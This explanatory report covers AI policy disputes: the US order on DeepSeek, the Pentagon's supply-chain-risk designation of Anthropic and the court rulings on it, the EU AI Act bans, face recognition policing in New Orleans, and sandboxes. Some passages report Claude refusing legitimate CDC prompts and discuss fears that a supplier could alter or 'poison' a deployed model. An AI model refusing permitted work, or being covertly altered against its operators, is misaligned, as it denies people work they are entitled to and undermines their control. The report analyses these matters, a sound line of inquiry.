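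The US order on DeepSeek has the opposite inconsistency. It names one Chinese developer and its affiliates, although Alibaba and Moonshot also publish models and are subject to the same laws. The order is too narrow if those laws are the danger. If the danger is a flaw in DeepSeek's models, the DHS should be able to describe a test that they fail and apply it to other suppliers, including American ones. A rule about where data goes would address the clearest risk more consistently. Agencies could refuse any AI service that sends government data where an adversary's intelligence services could obtain it, and allow downloaded models from any country if they pass the same security tests.

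Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the order by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. Chinese companies have begun to impose similar restrictions along national lines. Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code after reports that the tool contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described the code as an experiment from March to stop account abuse. Alibaba based its ban on something people had found in the product itself, which is more evidence than the DHS offered against DeepSeek's weights.

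## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

Anthropic, an American company, refused to let the military use Claude for two purposes. President Trump responded by telling US civilian agencies to stop using the company's products, a much wider ban than the one Anthropic had tried to impose on the government. His order came five months before the same agencies had to remove DeepSeek's products.

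### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

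In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on its platform GenAI.mil, and demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, an objection that could lapse as models improve. Its objection to surveillance was more lasting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold more location records, purchase histories and social media posts than its analysts could ever read, but a model could combine them into a profile of every resident.

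Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) points out that "any lawful purpose" arguably excludes both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, if the first is already illegal and the second probably violates international law under current conditions. Anthropic still had a reason to want the two exceptions in writing, because the department would otherwise judge for itself, and mostly in secret, what the law allows. If the department agreed that both uses were illegal, it would have given up little by accepting the exceptions.

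On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his negotiators to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

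### From a social media post to a removal order

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 pm on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Defense Department would get six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

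Civilian agencies obeyed within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed. The General Services Administration, which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its list of approved suppliers.

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Hegseth signed two on 3 March, one under Section 3252 and the other under Section 4713. Section 3252 covers the Defense Department's national security systems, such as those that command forces or form part of a weapon. Section 4713, part of a 2018 procurement law, defines the risk more broadly.

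The written case for the Section 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Contractors who had no part in the dispute

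On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Staff also had to write the ban into current and future contracts with defence suppliers, which extends it to companies that took no part in the negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Suppose a 12-person firm uses Claude to write scheduling software for a company that repairs military trucks. The repair company must keep Anthropic's products out of its Pentagon work, so it asks the firm to certify that it does the same. The firm has to find every place where it uses Claude for that customer, switch to another tool and retest its software. It may still use Claude for other work, such as a dentist's booking system, but running two sets of tools is inconvenient, and it might drop Claude altogether. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic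 FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to look for both direct and indirect uses and to check carefully what any certificate commits them to.

Code that Claude has already written is harder to deal with. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Anthropic's models. The App Association (2026), which represents software developers, warned of a heavy burden on small businesses that supply the government.

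The dispute also affected Anthropic's business outside defence. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, note that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. A court had suspended many of the measures from late March, so this growth doesn't show that they were harmless. But it suggests that Anthropic could absorb the loss of its Pentagon business far more easily than a small contractor could absorb the cost of replacing Claude.

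### California: Section 3252

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this describes covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Michael's main fear also turned out to be unfounded, because Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the department's systems, and the department tests each new model before using it. The government's lawyers eventually dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic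 might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could do that if they wanted to.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and his own department required. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contains no such discussion. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

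Lin went further and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. That is hard to believe, because the department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the same two restrictions were in force. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it before acting.

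Her ruling cancelled the Section 3252 designation. It also ended Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. His own lawyers conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. Civilian agencies may use Claude again, and the General Services Administration had already restored it after the March injunction. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the other court ruled. National Law Review reported no further action in the California case after the permanent injunction.

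### Washington: Section 4713

Anthropic did worse in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered it. According to MeriTalk, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. Anthropic had also asked the department to reconsider, but the department upheld its decision in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

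The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and Katsas thought this counted as manipulation.

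The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and within the contract. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and fair procedure claims. It held that any procedural shortfalls were harmless because hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Under that reasoning, an official who has already made up his mind is more easily excused for not hearing the other side first.

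Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats a contractor that honestly and openly enforces its restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Katsas's reading of "manipulate" could also apply to every other major developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. If such training makes a supplier a potential risk, the statute does little to limit whom the government may exclude. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

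The department did have some reason to worry about refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military unit might not have time to wait.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California result, because Lin had applied a narrower statute. That explains why the courts could disagree about what counts as a supply-chain risk, but not why one saw retaliation and unfair procedure and the other saw neither. After both rulings, the government's measures stood as follows.

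| Measure | What it prohibits | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's products by federal agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin cancelled it |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin cancelled it |
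| Section 4713 designation | Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

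### Military policy and the right not to sell

The main argument for Hegseth's position is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but cannot remove Amodei. A commander who relies on products from 20 suppliers also cannot stop to check 20 sets of terms, and a crew under attack from a swarm of drones cannot call a supplier for an exception. Michael testified that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

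Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, much as a tyre manufacturer can refuse to approve its tyres for racing without claiming any authority over races. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about how Claude fails. Its refusal did not leave the military without AI. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Anthropic's argument would be weaker if it were the only possible supplier of something soldiers needed to survive.

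Ending the contract would let the government keep control of policy and the company keep control of what it sells. Rozenshtein accepted that there were some real concerns about Claude's reliability as a military product but thought the government's response went beyond what the law allows. The Pentagon answered that ending its own contract would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. This is a fair concern about a targeting system, but it hardly justifies removing Claude from software that schedules truck repairs, and a ban limited to targeting systems could have addressed it.

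The government has since tried to avoid such disputes by settling the terms in advance. According to Mondaq, it proposed contract clauses that would let it use all the AI it buys for any lawful purpose. Suppliers would have to accept those terms or give up federal customers. If Congress instead banned a use, the ban would apply to the government whichever supplier it chose.

### Checking a promise inside a classified system

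Even if the Pentagon had accepted both exceptions, Anthropic could not have checked whether the department complied. The company cannot see the department's prompts. The government version of Claude gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitoring software cannot stop a request. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic's lack of access helped it in that court, because it meant the company could not switch off a deployed model during a battle. It also means that Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only from a leak, a whistleblower or a business partner.

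Asking partners how a model is used is also risky. An Anthropic executive asked a defence software company about Claude's use in an operation. Michael later cited the inquiry as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Anthropic could instead train Claude to refuse the prohibited tasks, which would not require anyone to monitor its use. The department could test the refusals before deployment, so they would not be hidden from it. But a model often cannot tell how its answer will be used. A request to pick out military vehicles in drone footage might come from an analyst writing a report or from software that will fire on them. The D.C. Circuit's majority also described trained refusals as manipulation. Its ruling gives the government a stronger case against a supplier that builds a limit into its model than against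 one that only writes the limit into a contract.

A third possibility is inspection by people with security clearances. Government auditors could read the risk scores, examine a sample of prompts and report violations to the congressional committees that oversee the military. Anthropic's own clearance might allow some of its staff to take part. Such checks would probably work better for surveillance than for weapons. Auditors could count how many Americans' records a system had searched, but they could not easily tell from the records whether an officer had studied a target before approving it.

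## Banned uses in the EU AI Act and in New Orleans's face recognition ordinance

A legislature can ban a use of AI outright, whereas Anthropic could only ask the Pentagon to accept its limits in a contract. The EU has banned uses in Article 5 of its AI Act, and New Orleans has done so in a city ordinance on police use of face recognition. Both laws restrict live face recognition, in which software checks people against a wanted list as they pass a camera.

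### What Article 5 bans

The original article has eight entries. It bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality, and social scoring, which means treating people badly because of unrelated or trivial past behaviour. Nobody may build a face recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, infer emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons, or use biometric data to guess someone's race, politics or sexual orientation. The last entry restricts live face recognition by police.

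Many of these bans are narrow. Police may still use AI to help assess a suspect if objective facts already link that person to a crime, according to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). The firm also notes that the ban on live recognition covers only police use, so companies may still sell such systems.

The EU's bans took effect on 2 February 2025. NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the Act uses the lower of the two figures. It also lets each country decide whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a police force that breaks a ban might face no fine.

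### The December 2026 ban on "nudification" tools

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The European Commission had not proposed this ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents member governments, added it to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament wanted an equivalent ban. In January 2026, the Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images from its Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

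William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider breaches the ban if its system is intended to produce such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A system's ability to produce such an image is not a breach by itself. A website that offers to undress people in photographs meets the first condition. A general image editor would meet the second if ordinary prompts regularly produced nude pictures of real people and its developer had done little to stop them. William Fry doubts that terms of service forbidding such images would be enough on their own.

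The test is harder to apply to open-weight models because it is unclear how much retraining by users counts as a significant change. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

The Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A pupil who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate would therefore be liable only under criminal law, if at all. The new ban targets the company that supplied the tool.

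### Twenty-two months of enforcement

National authorities enforce most of Article 5. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. But the 2026 amendments leave AI used by police to national authorities, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator.

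Countries have moved at different speeds. Denmark passed a law naming its authorities in May 2025, and Italy did the same in September. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, offers companies a detailed overview of the bans (*Prohibited practices*). Authorities also need staff who can examine AI systems, and a law or a web page is poor evidence that they have them. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* noted in August 2026 that member states were expected to ensure their authorities were properly designated and resourced, but gave no count of those that had.

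No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. The AI Office first used its investigative powers on 29 August, but it asked developers of general-purpose models about security, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On the day the nudification ban took effect, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

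The absence of fines could mean that companies dropped the banned products, or that few officials were looking for them. Fines may also be a poor measure of enforcement. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security, in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

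### When European police may scan a crowd

Suppose police want to scan faces at a railway station to find a man suspected of abducting a child. Their country must already have a law that allows live identification, because Article 5 only limits what governments may allow. A government may set stricter limits or not allow it at all.

The search must also have a permitted purpose. *Article 5* lets police look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also search to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may look for a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years. The abduction qualifies, but a search for pickpockets in the same station would not.

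Before they start, police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. They must limit each search to particular people, places and times, so permission to search one station for two days would not cover other stations or later dates. *Prohibited AI Practices*, an online guide to the Act, explains that in an emergency police can begin without permission if they request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Even with permission, they cannot make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from the software.

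The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service could scan the same station without following any of these steps. The word "exclusively" should prevent police from claiming this exemption for a system they also use for ordinary crime, but outsiders would find it hard to check how a secret system is used.

### Hungary's banned marches

Hungary's parliament tested these limits about six weeks after the EU ban took effect. On 18 March 2025, it prohibited assemblies that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. The law let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway and fine them up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

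Attending a banned march is a petty offence, not a crime with a four-year maximum sentence, so Hungarian police would have broken Article 5 if they had identified marchers live. But they could have recorded the march and searched the footage afterwards. The Act counts a search as "real-time" if there is only a short delay, so police could not avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, though they could by waiting until the following week. Hungarian police ordinarily send still pictures to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. The ban would not cover that process if it were slow enough.

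This distinction makes some sense for the abductor at the station, since live recognition lets officers seize someone on the spot and a later search does not. It protects a marcher much less, because she gets the same fine in the post whether the software recognises her during the march or days later. The timing also makes no difference if she stays at home because she fears the fine.

The Act classes later searches as high-risk, requires permission from a court or another authority to search for a suspect, and forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the same amendments that banned nudification tools postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, someone in the marcher's position has to rely mainly on data-protection law and the right to assemble.

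She would also have had trouble finding anyone to enforce Article 5. It already applied when Budapest Pride took place on 28 June 2025, but the Act's provisions on fines and national authorities took effect only on 2 August. More than 100,000 people marched despite the law, and in July the police announced that they would not take action against participants. The marchers therefore had no fine to challenge in court, which would have been the most direct way to test the limits of Article 5.

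### What New Orleans allowed in 2022

New Orleans replaced a complete ban on face recognition with a limited one. In 2020 it became one of a few American cities to prohibit the technology (The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). Killings then rose to levels last seen in the mid-2000s. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use face recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes (Insurance Journal, 2022). It added safeguards in August but dropped a plan to have a judge approve each search, because the city's criminal court judges wanted to know more about the technology first (The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, 2022).

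The New Orleans Police Department's *Use of Facial Recognition for Criminal Investigations* (2022) turns the ordinance into a procedure. A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect fills in a form, swears that other reasonable ways of identifying the person have failed, and gets a supervisor's approval. Trained examiners at a state centre in Baton Rouge run the search and return a match only if at least two of them agree. A match alone is not grounds for a stop or an arrest. Under the policy, police also "shall not use facial recognition technology as a surveillance tool".

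New Orleans detectives complained that the face recognition process took too long and often found nobody. From October 2022 until the spring of 2025, it helped in only one case that led to an arrest, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

### Alerts from Project NOLA

Meanwhile, officers had a faster source in Project NOLA, a non-profit that Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. Businesses and residents let it mount cameras on their buildings and pay a monthly fee, which starts at $20 for the simplest models, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The network has about 5,000 cameras in the city. Around 200 can recognise faces, and most of those are in or near the French Quarter.

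The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that these cameras had been searching for people on a watch list since early 2023. When the software found a likely match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. Project NOLA said it had played a part in at least 34 arrests. The newspaper found that at least four people had been charged only with nonviolent crimes, that officers usually did not mention the face recognition in their reports, and that the department had included none of these cases in its mandatory reports to the council.

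In a 2024 case, a detective investigating the theft of a mobile phone sent Lagarde stills of the thief from the city's own cameras. Project NOLA searched its recordings for the man's clothes, found a clearer view of his face and used it to suggest a name. The detective compared that name with photographs on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later a camera detected him in the French Quarter. Police mentioned Lagarde's help in their report but not the face recognition. A police sergeant told the newspaper that the detective had asked only for videos, not for the suspect's location.

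Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had stopped the app alerts on 8 April after a captain raised concerns. The newspaper had begun requesting records about two months earlier. Kirkpatrick also opened a review of how many officers had used the alerts and how often the matches were wrong. But the alerts still went to Project NOLA's staff, who passed on suspects' locations by phone, text and email.

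Two council members then proposed an ordinance to allow live recognition. The council postponed the debate several times, and one of the sponsors withdrew the proposal in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Some of the opposition concerned immigrants. The proposal forbade using the data for immigration enforcement, but Bolts reported that local advocates did not expect the ban to withstand state or federal pressure.

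In December 2025 Lagarde was still sending city police what he called "unsolicited" tips and running searches for state and federal agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). In September 2026 Bruce Reilly of the campaign group Voice of the Experienced complained that police had violated the city's ban and "nobody was held accountable" (The Lens' *It is time for New Orleans to pause on surveillance technology*, 2026).

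### When does a police force "use" someone else's software?

The district attorney, Jason Williams, argued that a call from Lagarde is no different from a call from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. Police do not own Lagarde's cameras and have no contract with him, so on this view they are only receiving tips.

The comparison is weak for the stolen phone because detectives do not send a neighbour pictures of a stranger and ask her to search weeks of recordings. The department's policy requires officers to send every face recognition request through its intelligence unit, so a detective who asks Lagarde directly for a name is probably in breach. Installing an app that reports the locations of named people also looks very much like using a surveillance tool, since the policy defines surveillance as observing or analysing the movements, behaviour or actions of identifiable people.

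Williams's argument is stronger when nobody requested the tip. The 2022 policy binds the department and its officers, and it is hard to say that an officer who answers the phone has used any software. Yet if Lagarde already knows whom the police want, the police can get nearly the same information without asking. The policy also requires officers to get approval before asking another jurisdiction, the state or a federal agency for a search, but it does not mention private organisations. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Michigan Public that the arrangement looks like a "shell game" that could get around the constitutional limits on police tracking.

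Police elsewhere have also got around limits by asking other agencies to run searches. Officers in Austin and San Francisco had neighbouring forces run searches that their own cities banned, according to the Washington Post. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that a New York investigator got a fire department official to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator, which a judge later found clearly violated police policy. The city's watchdog recommended formal authorisation and auditable records for every search through an outside agency.

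The EU's definition of law enforcement includes activities that others carry out on behalf of the police, so it would probably cover the stolen-phone case. It might not cover an organisation that watches the streets on its own initiative, but that organisation would still have to comply with the EU's general data-protection law, which restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. The United States has no comparable federal law.

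New Orleans could close most of the gap by regulating the tips officers receive as well as the searches they request. Officers would have to record every tip that came from face recognition, whoever sent it, and disclose it to the defendant. The New Orleans Police Department's undated draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would do part of this. It would require officers to log searches made through "any outside entity" and would add rules for software that tracks people by their clothes, which helped find the phone thief. But it would also replace the flat ban on surveillance with permission to locate people who are missing, wanted on a warrant, about to cause serious harm or under investigation for a listed crime, so the department would use face recognition much more.

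### The police case for live recognition

Kirkpatrick wants the city to run its own live system under rules that include a ban on identifying people at protests. Her main example is the escape of ten inmates from jail in May 2025. Police said Project NOLA had helped them identify two of the fugitives, according to NewsNation's *Questions around New Orleans police using AI in fugitive search*, though Axios counted one. Speed matters in such a case because if examiners in Baton Rouge match a still picture the next day, police learn who the person is but still don't know his current location.

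Arrest counts are also higher for the live system, with at least 34 for Project NOLA and one for the official procedure, but the comparison is weak because nobody has published a full list of Project NOLA's cases and police might have found some of those people anyway. An independent report on the 2025 New Year's Day attack that killed 14 people on Bourbon Street found that the police were understaffed and recommended drones and other new tools, but not face recognition.

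Tim Blake, a French Quarter bar owner with one of the face recognition cameras over his door, told Michigan Public that he and his staff feel safer. Businesses like his have reason to want the cameras because thieves and drug dealers prey on the tourists they depend on. London police also use live face recognition, from vans parked in busy places, and the city says it has never led to a false arrest. That record suggests that careful officers can catch errors before an arrest, though a person stopped and questioned because of a false match still loses time and some privacy.

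### Who pays for a false match

The number of false alerts depends heavily on the length of the watch list. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces a day, and each comparison with a different person's photo has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a match. With 250 people on the list, the software makes 25 million comparisons and produces about 25 false alerts a day. With 30,000 people, it makes 3 billion comparisons and produces about 3,000. Project NOLA had about 250 people on its "hot lists" in December 2025, but in 2023 it described a database of more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals".

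NIST tests found higher false match rates for Asian and African American faces, and higher still for African American women, according to EPIC's *Project Dystopia*. Those tests are several years old, and the best programs have improved. But in results published in December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory found large racial gaps in false match rates in the software British police use to search still pictures. At one setting, the software returned a false match in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 4.0% for Asian people, compared with 0.04% for white people. A stricter setting reduces these errors, so the harm depends on both the software and how police set it up.

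Lagarde will not name the maker of his software, so outsiders cannot look up how it performed. The Washington Post noticed that several of the cameras look nearly identical to models from Dahua, a Chinese company whose products American police are barred from buying with federal money.

By May 2025, reporters had documented at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after a face recognition match. A year later the count was over a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). The true number is probably higher, because people can trace an arrest to a false match only if someone tells them about the match.

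A well-documented wrongful arrest began in Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans. In June 2022 someone used a stolen credit card to buy two purses for more than $8,000. A detective sought a warrant against Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia man who had reportedly never been to Louisiana, based only on a face recognition match, according to the lawsuit described by Fortune (2023). Reid spent nearly a week in jail. The sheriff's office later paid $200,000 to settle his case (Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*).

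Police have also acted on errors made by private operators. In 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger carried several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph. A police officer arrested him anyway, and he spent hours in handcuffs, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The casino's security director later said about 10% of alerts were false, while a former guard said up to half were (Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*). Either rate is high enough that an officer needed to look at the licence before making an arrest.

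Hidden use also harms people the software identified correctly. Danny Engelberg, the chief public defender in New Orleans, told the Washington Post that a private organisation does not have to share information about its matches, even when it could be critical evidence in court. Without that information, a defence lawyer cannot ask how similar the faces were or whether the software suggested anyone else.

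### What a scanned person can learn and challenge

This section compares the EU's written rules, as they apply in a country that has chosen to allow live identification, with what actually happened in New Orleans.

| | EU country that allows live police scanning | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a search | A court or independent authority | A police supervisor for still pictures; Project NOLA itself for live scanning |
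| What the public can see | Yearly totals; police entries in the EU database are secret | Police reports to the council, which omitted the alerts; whatever Project NOLA posts |
| What a scanned person can find out | They can request their data, though police may refuse in order to protect an investigation | Little, since police reportedly kept no record of the alerts |
| Where to complain | The national AI or data-protection authority, or a court | City officials, or a federal court if police violated the person's rights |
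| What can happen to the police | An order to stop and delete the data; a fine only if national law allows it | Discipline or possible prosecution of officers |

In both places, most people would never know that a camera had compared their face with a list. To compensate, the European rules require someone outside the police to examine the search before it starts, or within a day. New Orleans relies more on people complaining afterwards, which is difficult if records are missing, as criticism stored in the AI Incident Database claims.

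Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because the people who host his cameras can unplug them. This gives a bar owner a say, but not the customers and passers-by whose faces the camera scans.

In *Recognition is powerful. Accountability is even more powerful* (The Lens, 2026), a New Orleans man who has run a community rebuilding organisation for 16 years described how hard it was to complain. By his account, a casino gave police inaccurate information based on face recognition in the spring of 2026, and the police publicly linked him to a crime he had not committed. He wrote letters, hired a lawyer and asked for an apology, but the mayor's office did not answer. A council member took up his case only after someone from his church who knew the member personally stepped in.

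## Regulatory sandboxes in the European Union and Utah

Bans suit uses that lawmakers have already judged unacceptable. For products whose risks are less settled, the EU and the US state of Utah use regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests its product under official supervision. An EU sandbox helps a firm learn to comply with the AI Act and shields it from fines in the meantime. Utah goes further and suspends some of its rules, so a firm can do things that would otherwise be illegal, such as letting software renew a prescription.

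### From application to exit report

Suppose a firm with 15 employees has written software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classifies such software as high-risk, so before selling it the firm must control the software's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The firm doesn't know what evidence would prove that the rankings treat men and women fairly.

Under Articles 57 and 58 of the EU AI Act, a firm can apply to its national authority to join a sandbox, and the authority must answer within three months. Small firms based in the EU get priority and normally pay nothing. The European Commission's draft rules for sandboxes would let authorities recover their costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

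The firm and the authority then agree on a plan that sets out the aims, methods and timetable of the test. During the test, officials advise the firm and look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If they find a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce, they can stop the test. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and learned. Whoever later assesses the product must take the report into account favourably, but the product could still fail the assessment. The report stays confidential unless both sides agree to publish it, so a competitor with the same question about fairness may never see the answer.

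Authorities may not fine a firm under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Prighter, a compliance company, notes that this protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took part in the supervision. The recruitment firm tests its software on people's CVs, so it would want its data-protection authority involved from the start.

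The protection covers only fines, so a job applicant harmed by a test can still sue the firm for compensation under ordinary liability law. A firm also cannot use a sandbox to try out a banned practice such as social scoring.

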